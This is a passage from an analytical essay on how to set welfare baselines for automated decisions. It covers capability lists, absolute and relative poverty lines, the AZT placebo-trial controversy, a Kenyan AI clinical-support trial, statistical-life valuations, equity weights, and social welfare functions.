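The simplest absolute standard is a list of things that everyone needs. In 1976 the International Labour Organization urged governments to put basic needs first, by which it meant enough food, shelter and clothing for every household, along with services such as safe water, schools and health care. Len Doyal and Ian Gough defended the idea philosophically in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), arguing that physical health and autonomy are needs in every culture because people can't pursue any goals without them.

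The trouble with a list of goods is that the same goods do more for some people than for others. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than her neighbour to get to work, and someone with intestinal parasites needs more food to be equally well nourished. Sen therefore proposed to look at capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do or be things. Nussbaum turned this into a list of ten:

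- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and safety from assault
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- affiliation, which includes living without humiliation
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

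Nussbaum thinks governments owe every citizen a minimum of each capability, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In her view, a high salary doesn't compensate a woman for living in fear of assault.

That is plausible, but it's awkward for anyone who has to programme a decision. The single baseline *d* that Beckers and colleagues assign to each person becomes ten baselines, with no set rate for trading one off against another. Suppose operators must cut power to one of two districts, which would stop either children in the first from studying after dark or people in the second from cooking safely. Nussbaum would call this a tragic choice, in which somebody has a justified complaint whatever the operators do.

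A planner can also apply a threshold strictly or more mildly. Under the strict version, a loss counts as harm only if it leaves someone below the line. Under the milder version, every loss counts, but losses below the line get more weight. In 2007, the philosopher Paula Casal similarly distinguished the claim that it matters to get people above a threshold from the claim that nothing about distribution matters once they are there, and one can accept the first but reject the second.

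### What a linen shirt costs

Even if everyone agreed on the list, the same item could cost much more in one place than in another. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that an English day labourer in Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), the sociologist Peter Townsend defined people as poor if they lacked the resources for the diets, activities and living conditions customary in their own society. Under that definition, a poverty line should vary with a society's living standards.

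Sen objected to purely relative measures of poverty in his 1983 essay *Poor, Relatively Speaking*. Nearly everyone went short of food in the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, but such a measure might show little poverty there, since few people had much less than their neighbours. It could also show poverty where there plainly is none, such as in a town where one resident can buy only one Cadillac a day while the others can buy two.

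Sen accepted that Smith's labourer needed the shirt. The labourer and a Roman need the same capability, to appear in public without shame, but the labourer has to buy more to get it. So a standard can be absolute in capabilities and relative in goods. In Sen's example, if a child in London can't follow school lessons without a television at home, then a London child who has no television is worse off in this respect than a child in Tanzania who has none either.

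Townsend replied in 1985 that even the most basic needs are social. How much food people need depends on the work their society gives them, and what counts as shelter depends on ideas about privacy and who should sleep where. Townsend also feared that talk of an absolute core would encourage governments to provide only the bare minimum. Sen answered that a standard is absolute if it judges people by whether they fall short of some minimum, rather than by whether they have less than others. Such a standard can change over time and cover more than food.

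By the end, Sen and Townsend agreed about most actual cases but still disagreed about someone who can do everything on the list but has much less than everyone nearby. Townsend's definition could count that person as poor, while Sen's would not. Sen's version is safer for an AI system that compares populations, because under a purely relative standard, a large loss shared by a whole country might not count.

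In the power shortage, giving both districts a standard of 12 hours treats electricity as if it were the capability. If schools in District A set homework online and schools in B use paper, a child in A needs more electricity to get the same education. Perhaps the right figures are 14 hours for A and 10 for B. A's residents would then have a claim based on how their district works rather than on what they are used to. But the operators should still cut A's power, because a cut would leave A with 20 hours, well above 14, whereas it would leave B with 4, well below 10.

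### Two poverty lines

The World Bank measures poverty against both fixed and relative lines. Its international poverty line, which marks extreme poverty, is $3.00 per person per day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) estimated that 10.4% of the world's population lived below it in 2024. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *March 2026 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform* (2026) gives the 2026 projection as 10.0%.

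The extreme line captures how the poorest countries define poverty, as the World Bank (2025) explains, so it reveals little about richer ones. For them the Bank publishes higher fixed lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day. It also publishes a societal poverty line, which rises with a country's income. When the Bank introduced this line in 2018, it was

$1.00 + half the country's median daily consumption,

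in 2011 prices, and never less than the extreme line, which was then $1.90. In a country where the median person consumed $4 a day, the societal line was $3. Where the median was $40, it was $21. About 2.1 billion people were below the societal line in 2015, compared with 736 million in extreme poverty.

The fixed dollar in the Bank's formula partly addresses the problem in Sen's hunger winter example. If the line were just half the median, halving everyone's consumption would leave the poverty rate unchanged. Under the Bank's formula, if a country's median fell from $4 to $2, its line would fall only from $3 to $2, so half its people would be at or below the line.

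The societal line is a poor baseline for comparing people in different countries, though. Someone living on $20 a day in the $40 country falls a dollar below the line, while someone living on $2.10 in the $2 country is above it. An AI system that used only this line would direct help to the person with nearly ten times as much. In terms of Sen's distinction, the first person may be unable to take part in the life of their society, which is a real deprivation. But the second almost certainly lacks several other capabilities, including adequate nutrition, that the societal line doesn't capture.

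### Where the line falls, and who draws it

In June 2025 the World Bank raised the extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, so a person living on $2.80 a day was newly counted as extremely poor even though their income hadn't changed. Our World in Data (2025) reports that the Bank's count rose by 125 million people, while Moatsos (2025) puts the increase at 200 million. Part of the increase in the line was inflation, because the old line was in 2017 prices, but the line rose substantially even after adjusting for that. Moatsos also points out that a commission under the economist Tony Atkinson had advised the Bank not to change the line until 2030.

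Any cut-off on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary. When American cardiologists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure to 130/80 in 2017, the share of American adults who had it rose from about a third to nearly half. An arbitrary cut-off does little damage when not much depends on which side of it a person is on, but it does a lot if an AI system has the goal of minimising the *number* of people below $3. Such a system would count raising someone from $2.95 to $3.00 as progress, but not raising someone else from $1.00 to $2.90. Sen criticised headcounts for this in 1976. Measuring how far people fall short, as in the power-shortage calculation, avoids the problem.

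The strict threshold also ignores losses above the line, like the few IQ points that Unruh's professor lost. With a strict standard of 12 hours, the operators should take 12 hours a day from District A if that would spare B a single minute. The milder threshold gives more sensible results. Suppose an hour lost below the standard counts three times as much as an hour lost above it. Taking 4 hours from A then counts as 4, and taking 4 from B counts as 12, so the cut still falls on A. But the operators would not spare B an hour if that meant taking more than three from A. B's residents are therefore protected without the strict version, which A's residents have good reason to resist.

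A more political objection is that a universal standard imposes some people's values on others. Nussbaum replies that her list of capabilities protects opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat the same amount, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Nussbaum also lets each society decide the details of what an item requires. This answers much of the objection, but deciding that everyone should have an opportunity still involves judging that it is worth having. Sen refused to endorse any fixed list and thought the public should debate which capabilities matter for the purpose at hand. That is more democratic, but a majority can set a low standard for a minority, and an automated system needs some list before the debate is over.

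The World Bank bases its poverty lines on those set by governments, and for the 2025 revision it compiled 1,747 national lines from 163 countries. It is therefore unfair to call the $3 line a standard that officials in Washington invented for the poor. But a government that can't afford much may set a low line because it expects little for its citizens. A supposedly absolute standard would then contain an expectation baseline, based on what ministries expect rather than what villagers expect. One way to avoid this is to calculate the cost of meeting needs directly, as the economist Robert Allen did in 2017. He worked out the cheapest diets that met nutritional requirements in different countries, then added the cost of housing and other necessities.

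### Women who would have received no drug

In the 1990s, medical researchers argued over whether to apply local or universal standards to trials that affected how many babies contracted HIV. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France, known as ACTG 076, showed that the drug zidovudine, or AZT, made pregnant women with HIV much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. The treatment was elaborate. According to the official notice *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant*, women took the drug five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy, and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it every six hours for six weeks.

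Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* puts the cost at about $800 per patient. Health services in poor countries couldn't afford that, and many women there first visited a clinic late in pregnancy. Yet most of the roughly 500,000 infants who contracted HIV from their mothers each year were born in developing countries, according to CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*.

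Researchers therefore tested shorter and cheaper courses of AZT. In 15 of 16 trials in developing countries, the women in the control group received a placebo. Bayer (2016) notes that American government agencies funded nine of the trials, and that the World Health Organization had recommended placebo controls as the best way to get rapid and valid results.

Two of the trials reported these rates of transmission, shown with those from the original trial:

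| Trial | AZT | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| United States and France, long course | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Bangkok, short course, no breastfeeding | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| Abidjan, short course, breastfeeding, at three months | 15.7% | 24.9% |

The Bangkok figures come from *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) and the Abidjan figures from *Short-course oral zidovudine for prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV-1* (1999). The short course worked, but in Bangkok about 19 of every 100 women on placebo passed the virus to their babies, at a time when doctors knew of a treatment that would have protected most of those babies.

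Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at the consumer group Public Citizen, called the trials unethical in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers should have compared the short course with the long one and asked how much they could shorten the treatment without losing its benefit. They also disputed that "no treatment" was a medical standard. Governments offered none because they couldn't afford drug companies' prices, they argued, not because doctors had concluded it was the right care.

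The journal's executive editor, Marcia Angell, supported them. Her *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* gives as a basic rule that a control group must receive the best known treatment if an effective one exists. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had said the men probably wouldn't have received treatment anyway.

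Angell's comparison of the AZT trials to Tuskegee was harsh, and *Clinical trials in developing countries* recounts that two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over it. The Tuskegee researchers deceived their subjects and had no cheap new treatment to test, while the AZT researchers were looking for one that women like those in the trials could get. But Angell was right that both studies were defended with the same argument about what would have happened to the subjects anyway.

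Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, defended the trials. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, they argued that the long course was expensive, that it required more medical monitoring than developing countries could provide, and that a placebo group would give a faster answer and so spare more infants. In a passage Angell quotes, they said that care at the trial sites did "not include any HIV prophylactic intervention at all" and that the trials would compare the short course with this local standard.

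That defence includes a good scientific argument. Suppose a trial without a placebo had found transmission rates of 12% on the short course and 7% on the long one. A health ministry that couldn't afford the long course would still want to know whether the short course was better than no treatment. Past records might not have settled the question, because the rate without treatment varied from place to place, as the placebo column shows.

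A trial without a placebo could still be informative. Angell mentions that the NIH had pressed Marc Lallemant to include a placebo group in a study in Thailand, but his team gave every woman AZT and varied how long mothers and babies took it. The shortest combination did worse than the longest. Transmission occurred in 4.7% of cases when the mother had long treatment and the baby had short treatment, compared with 6.5% when both had long treatment, and the team judged the two equivalent. This result was useful for any country that could pay for part of the long course, but less useful for one that could pay for only a few weeks of pills.

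### What they would have got and what they were owed

The claim that local care is the right comparison can mean that the women would otherwise have received nothing, which was probably true of most of them. It can also mean that the researchers owed them nothing, which is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the factual one.

The Bangkok figures show how much depends on which comparison one uses. Taking the placebo rate as an estimate of what would have happened without the trial, and 7.6% as a rough estimate for the long course, the differences per 100 births are:

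| Compared with | Women on placebo | Women on the short course |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | No difference | 9.5 fewer babies with HIV |
| The long course | 11.3 more babies with HIV | 1.8 more babies with HIV |

The trial helped half the women and harmed nobody when measured against the baseline in the first row, but the placebo group did very badly when measured against the one in the second. The defenders used the first baseline to answer a complaint based on the second.

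Defenders of the trial could reply that it makes little sense to condemn a trial that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without it. If the rule had been "the best treatment or none", sponsors might have stayed away, and no woman in Bangkok would have received AZT. Philosophers who write about exploitation take this argument seriously. It is strongest when the sponsor couldn't do more. But treating the 200 or so women in Bangkok's placebo group at $800 each would have cost about $160,000, which the American government could afford even if many local health services could not. Also, an institution that controls the alternative can make almost any offer look generous by threatening to offer nothing.

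What people are owed also depends on who owes it. A ministry of health with a few dollars to spend per citizen may do nothing wrong by not providing an $800 treatment. But researchers who enrol a woman, take her blood and follow her baby for months take on a responsibility to her that they don't have to every pregnant woman in the country. In *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, Brock (2002) likewise thinks that assurances about participants' future care address worries about exploitation better than assurances that the drug will be available throughout the country.

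The practical dispute over AZT ended quickly. Investigators dropped the placebo from a trial in Ethiopia in October 1997. In February 1998, after the short course succeeded in Thailand, the sponsors announced they would stop using placebos there and in Côte d'Ivoire.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of ethics for research on people, now largely supports the critics' position. The 2024 version requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, without limiting the comparison to treatments available locally. Researchers may use a placebo only if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from going without the best proven treatment. The second exception could allow a placebo for mild headaches but not one that leaves babies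 exposed to HIV, however good the scientific reasons. Sponsors and researchers must also arrange continued treatment for participants who still need it after a trial, if the treatment proved beneficial and reasonably safe, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

Such an absolute standard can demand the impossible. A woman who first visits a clinic in her 36th week of pregnancy can't start treatment in her 14th. The formula from Beckers and colleagues handles this well because it caps the baseline at what some available action could achieve. Researchers would owe her the best treatment she could still receive, including a drip during labour if they could supply one. But they have to base the cap on what they can do for her, not on what her government has been doing.

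### AI tools in clinics with few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An AI tool that isn't good enough to replace a doctor in Oslo might still help a great deal in a clinic that has no doctor. The makers of these tools can therefore argue, with some justification, that the tools should be compared with the care patients get now.

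The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who typically have three years of training and an internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool, AI Consult, that sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a warning after a red signal before going on, but still decides what to do.

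*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, which Penda had randomly assigned to half of the officers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

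Those are improvements over usual care. The paper's figures also imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Treatment in roughly half the visits therefore still fell short of a standard of competent treatment for everyone. Both percentages are uncertain, because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there had been an error. The standard was also partly local. Korom and colleagues told the raters which resources the clinics had, presumably so that they wouldn't penalize an officer for not ordering a scan the clinic couldn't perform.

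Better notes didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of a later version with 9,691 Penda patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. An expert panel again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. Okumu (2026) points out the contrast between the two studies in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The findings are compatible, since most patients at a primary care clinic recover whether or not the officer writes a good treatment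 plan.

The tool may still matter a great deal to a few people. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

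Withholding AI Consult from half the officers can be defended because nobody had shown that it improved patients' health, so there was no proven treatment to withhold. The later trial suggests that the doubt was justified. The AZT researchers could not defend their placebo group this way. If a larger trial finds that the tool saves lives, withholding it again will be much harder to defend. One of the ethics committee's reasons for not requiring extra consent in the first study was weaker. The committee said that patients received the care they would have received anyway during the rollout, which, taken alone, is the argument Angell rejected.

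Once a tool is in use, its makers and buyers can owe patients whatever they are able to provide at reasonable cost. That doesn't include a doctor for everyone in Nairobi tomorrow, because there aren't enough doctors. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient in the trial, so price is a weak excuse for leaving a clinic with an outdated one. A shortage of doctors doesn't justify less safety testing either. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the expert panel judged 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Ethics committees and county authorities approved the research, but no device regulator had set a safety standard for the tool itself, because Kenya's had decided that the product was outside its remit.

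The standard "better than what they have now" also varies with time and place. Guideline adherence at Penda had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% before it adopted AI Consult. The same tool might help more in a worse clinic, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, or less if nobody there has time to read the warnings. A company that only had to improve on existing care could meet that standard most easily where care was worst.

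AI Consult's instructions set part of the baseline. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories. Korom and colleagues thought the alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how officers worked, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer. Both changes make sense, because officers learn to ignore warnings they can't act on. But a green signal can then mean that the patient received either everything they needed or only what the clinic could offer. Penda could separately record when a patient needed an unavailable test, without interrupting anyone. Otherwise, a later system trained on those records could learn that patients in Nairobi don't need that test.

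## Do money measures of harm favour richer populations?

A government choosing between a safer road, a cleaner river and a steadier power supply needs a common unit to compare them, and its economists usually use money. In cost-benefit analysis, they normally value a harm at the amount the people affected would pay to avoid it. A project passes if its benefits, added up over everyone, exceed its costs.

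But how much people would pay to avoid a harm depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose each household in District A would pay $4 to avoid a four-hour power cut, while each household in District B, with a twentieth of the income, would pay 50 cents. If the districts have equal populations, an AI system that minimises the total cost of outages, measured this way, will cut power to B rather than A, even if B's residents need it far more.

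### Paying to avoid a loss, or accepting money for it

Economists can ask how much someone would pay to avoid a loss (willingness to pay) or how much money would persuade them to accept it (willingness to accept). The second figure is usually larger. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt pooled 76 studies and found that people typically wanted about three times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

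Loss aversion explains part of the gap between what people would pay to avoid a harm and what they would demand to accept it. Income explains some of the rest, since it limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. The gap also tends to be larger for things that money can't easily replace, such as health.

Choosing between the two questions means choosing a baseline. Suppose a factory would gain $200 per resident by dumping waste in a village's river. Each resident could pay at most $50 to stop it, but wouldn't accept less than $500 to allow it. If the villagers have a right to clean water, the factory would have to pay them more than it gains. If the factory has a right to dump, the villagers can't afford to pay it to stop. Analysts often use willingness to pay even for losses, partly because it gives more cautious figures. In this village, that would mean assuming the residents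 have no right to clean water.

### The value of a statistical life

The same method puts a price on the risk of death. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, gives the example of 10,000 workers who each receive an extra $1,200 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. On average, one of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra $12 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL describes how people trade money against very small risks. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that it isn't the value anyone places on preventing a certain death.

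American estimates imply that the average resident would pay nearly $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. In the poorest countries that would be most or all of a year's income, so nobody could expect people there to pay it. Analysts therefore adjust the figure when they apply it to another country:

VSL in new country = VSL in base country × (income in new country / income in base country)^elasticity.

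The income elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, the VSL is proportional to income. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses 1 as its default but advises analysts to test other values:

| | VSL, elasticity of 1 | VSL, alternative elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | $19.2 million | $12.1 million (0.5) |
| United States | $8.5 million | |
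| European Union | $8.4 million | |
| World | $2.7 million | |
| Tanzania | $240,000 | $127,000 (1.5) |

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) presents interim figures produced for the World Health Organization. They start from a higher American value, 13.4 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices), which is 156 times American income per head. Applying the same multiple to income per head everywhere gives a world average of 3.76 million.

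These figures look more precise than they are, because few studies cover poorer countries. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. The figures also depend on how analysts classify a country. The OECD notes that a country with a GDP of $13,485 per head would have a VSL of $1.7 million if it were classified as high-income and $1.1 million if it weren't.

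There is a good argument for letting the VSL vary with income when people are buying their own protection. If Tanzania's government valued each life at the American figure when planning roads, it would spend money on crash barriers that its citizens would rather spend on food or schools. But the argument doesn't apply to deciding who should bear a risk. An AI system that treated these numbers as measures of harm would count 79 deaths in Tanzania as less harmful than one in Luxembourg.

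Governments rarely make that kind of comparison between their own citizens. American agencies use one VSL for all residents, rich or poor, a practice Viscusi has long defended. The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, but suggests that a single value may suit a group such as the EU, where each country typically has one vote. That reason for counting deaths equally is political, and it doesn't extend to people outside the group, such as Tanzanians, even though dying is no less bad for them.

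### The Summers memo and the 1995 climate report

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed an internal memo suggesting that the Bank encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. It gave three reasons. Illness and death cost less in lost earnings where wages are lowest. Extra pollution does less damage where the air is still clean, as in thinly populated parts of Africa. And people care more about a clean environment as they get richer, so a slightly higher risk of prostate cancer matters less where many children die before they are five. The memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable".

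After the memo leaked, Brazil's environment secretary, José Lutzenberger, told Summers that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane". Summers said the passage was meant ironically, and Lant Pritchett, a junior colleague, later said he had drafted the memo.

The second reason concerns physical damage and would apply even if everyone had the same income, but the other two depend on the victims being poor. Suppose a waste plant is moved from a rich town that would pay $10 million to be rid of it to a poor town that would pay $1 million to keep it out. Cost-benefit analysis shows a gain of $9 million. If the rich town also pays the poor one $5 million, and the poor town's residents freely accept, both towns may well be better off by their own standards. The problem is that the calculation shows the same gain if the rich town pays nothing, because the usual test requires only that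 the winners *could* compensate the losers.

The memo anticipated moral objections and argued that people could use the same objections against nearly every Bank proposal for freer markets. That is a fair challenge, but it could equally be a reason to check whether the people who lost out from those proposals received any compensation.

A similar dispute broke out in 1995 over the second assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. One chapter reported estimates of global damage that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, organised protests, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, urged other governments to reject the figures. The chapter's writing team, led by the economist David Pearce, replied that the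 figures measured willingness to pay for lower risks, not the worth of human beings, and refused to rewrite the chapter. In the summary they approved, governments distanced themselves from the figures, saying that the value of life has meaning beyond money.

Pearce was right about what the figures measured. The problem was adding them up to decide how much climate damage mattered. Rich countries had produced most of the emissions, so a farmer in Bangladesh faced a risk created mainly by other people. She could reasonably ask why the value placed on harm to her should depend on her ability to pay.

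### Equity weights

In 1997 Pearce and two other authors of the chapter, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, set out how to correct such totals with equity weights. An analyst multiplies each person's money loss by

(reference income / own income)^ε,

where ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ε is 0, a dollar matters equally to everyone. If it is 1, doubling someone's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them, so losing 1% of income is equally bad for rich and poor.

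Take two people who earn 60,000 and 3,000 a year, each of whom would pay 2% of their income to avoid the same injury:

| | Richer person's harm | Poorer person's harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1,200 | 60 |
| ε = 1, reference income 60,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| ε = 1.5, reference income 60,000 | 1,200 | 5,367 |
| ε = 1.5, reference income 3,000 | 13 | 60 |

Without weights, the richer person's injury counts 20 times as much as the poorer person's. With ε = 1 the two count equally, and with ε = 1.5 the poorer person's counts about 4.5 times as much. In the power shortage, weighting with ε = 1 and A's income as the reference raises the 50 cents that a household in B would pay to $10, compared with $4 in A, so the system would cut A's power instead.

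When ε is above 1, giving up 2% of income is a bigger sacrifice for a poorer person, so a poorer person who would pay that much to avoid an injury must want to avoid it more than a richer person who would pay the same share. The same injury therefore counts for more when the poorer person suffers it. It could well be worse for them, as a broken leg is worse for a labourer without sick pay than for an office worker. But the difference could also be an artefact of assuming that both would pay 2%. In general, the poorer person's harm counts 20^(ε − *e*) times as much, where *e* is the income elasticity of willingness to pay, so the two harms count equally only if ε equals *e*.

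The choice of reference income changes the totals but not the ranking. Moving it from 60,000 to 3,000 divides every weighted figure by the same number, about 89 when ε = 1.5. The ranking can still be wrong if an analyst weights harms but not the cost of preventing them. Suppose the richer person could prevent the poorer one's injury for 200. With ε = 1, the injury counts as 1,200 and the cost as 200 if the reference income is 60,000, or 60 and 10 if it is 3,000. Prevention is worthwhile either way. But an analyst who used the lower reference income and forgot to weight the cost would compare 60 with 200 and wrongly decide against prevention.

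### What governments do

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, allowed agencies to use such weights, with an exponent of 1.4 and the national median as the reference income. Viscusi calculates that, with a median of $75,000, a dollar counted as $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as less than 10 cents for one on $400,000. Agencies didn't have to use the weights and still had to publish unweighted totals (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

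The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for the weights on the grounds that a dollar of impact should represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Many specialists disagreed, and every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights. Viscusi points out that a $25,000 house owned by a household with an income of $25,000 would count as $116,400. An agency could then justify spending $100,000 to protect the house, though the owner would surely prefer $70,000 in cash. That is a strong argument for giving people cash, if someone will actually do it. If nobody will, the argument has the same gap as the waste plant calculation.

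A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, objects that weights hide a value judgment in the numbers. Leaving them out also hides one, because it amounts to setting ε at 0.

Weights can also overcorrect. American agencies already used one VSL for everyone, so the OMB told them not to apply the weights to deaths. Viscusi calculates that if they had, preventing a death would have counted as $55.87 million in a household with an income of $25,000 and $320,000 in one with an income of $1 million. The OMB justified the exemption by assuming that the VSL rises with income at the same rate as its weights fall, with an elasticity of 1.4. Viscusi replies that most American evidence puts the VSL's elasticity below 1. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*, for example, estimates 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States. Viscusi seems right about the evidence,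 but an agency that wants to count deaths equally doesn't need the OMB's assumption.

An executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed the OMB to revoke the guidance and reinstate the 2003 version, which the OMB did in February.

The UK government still uses weights. Its *Green Book (2026)* gives an exponent of 1.3 and requires officials to show weighted results beside unweighted ones. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the corresponding figure at 1.0 for comparing future costs with present ones, but cites published estimates of up to 1.5. In the injury example, an exponent of 1.3 makes the poorer person's harm count about 2.5 times as much as the richer person's, and 1.0 makes them equal. The weights do little for people abroad, because the government defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents.

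Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended applying equity weights to climate damage across borders since 2007, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. It uses German income as the reference, so it values damage anywhere as if it had happened in Germany. This avoids a problem that *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* finds in earlier methods, which didn't value a country's own losses at its own prices. For emissions in 2026, the agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €1,000 if future generations count equally and €350 if their welfare counts for less the later they live. The method doesn't adjust for differences in income within Germany.

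### Asking the people affected

Equity weights rely on an analyst's estimate of what money is worth to people, but researchers can also ask people directly. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor families cash, and it had relied on its staff's moral judgments to do so. In 2019 it funded the research organisation IDinsight to find out what people like the recipients thought. *Measuring people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* (Stein and Li, 2021) describes the survey, which covered about 2,000 people in rural Ghana and Kenya.

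Redfern, Li and colleagues, in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, explain that the survey asked two kinds of question. The first was the usual kind, about paying for a small reduction in risk. The second asked people to divide public money between cash transfers and programmes that save lives. Because the money was public, people's own poverty didn't limit their answers to the second kind. They also didn't have to think about tiny probabilities, and they could take other people's interests into account.

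IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) found that respondents placed a higher value on preventing a death than most extrapolations from rich countries predicted. They also valued the lives of children under five more highly than those of older people. Both results differed from GiveWell's earlier assumptions, and Stein and Li say the results helped update its 2019 model. The results also suggest that scaling down an American value of a statistical life by income can understate how much poor people care about survival.

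But the survey didn't produce a single rate of exchange. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) reports that about 38% of respondents chose to prevent child deaths at every amount of money offered as the alternative, up to $10 million. Counting each of those answers as $10 million would bring the average to at least $3.8 million, more than the OECD's figure for the world. A median would be much less sensitive to those answers, but it would ignore how strongly the respondents felt. Some of them may have been rejecting the idea of pricing a child's life. GiveWell has doubted that the results represent a credible set of preferences, and in 2025 it funded IDinsight to pilot better methods.

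Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only how people in Ghana and Kenya trade lives against income in communities like their own, not how a death in Kenya compares with one in Luxembourg. To make that comparison, a planner can count deaths or years of life lost, and use money only to measure the cost of prevention.

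## How would a welfare-maximising AI settle a conflict over redistribution?

Counting deaths or years of life doesn't help with a dispute over income, because one side loses the same money that the other gains. Suppose Peter earns $90,000 a year and Paul earns $30,000, and a government asks an AI system how much, if any, of Peter's income to transfer to Paul. The system can't maximise welfare until someone chooses a social welfare function, and some of these functions protect Peter's current income while others ignore it.

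### Four rules

Write *u*₁ for Peter's welfare and *u*₂ for Paul's. Economists and philosophers mostly argue about four rules:

| Rule | What it maximises | What the planner must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | *u*₁ + *u*₂ | The size of one person's gain and another's loss |
| Priority to the worse off | *g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂), where *g* rises ever more slowly | The size of gains and losses, and how well off each person is |
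| Maximin | min(*u*₁, *u*₂) | Who is worse off |
| Nash product | (*u*₁ − *f*₁) × (*u*₂ − *f*₂) | Nothing between people, but it needs a fallback *f* for each |

Under the priority rule, a gain counts for more if it goes to someone with lower welfare. Maximin is the extreme case, in which only the welfare of the worst-off person counts. It is close to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether those include private companies, so it is doubtful that the principle applies to every dispute someone brings to a chatbot.

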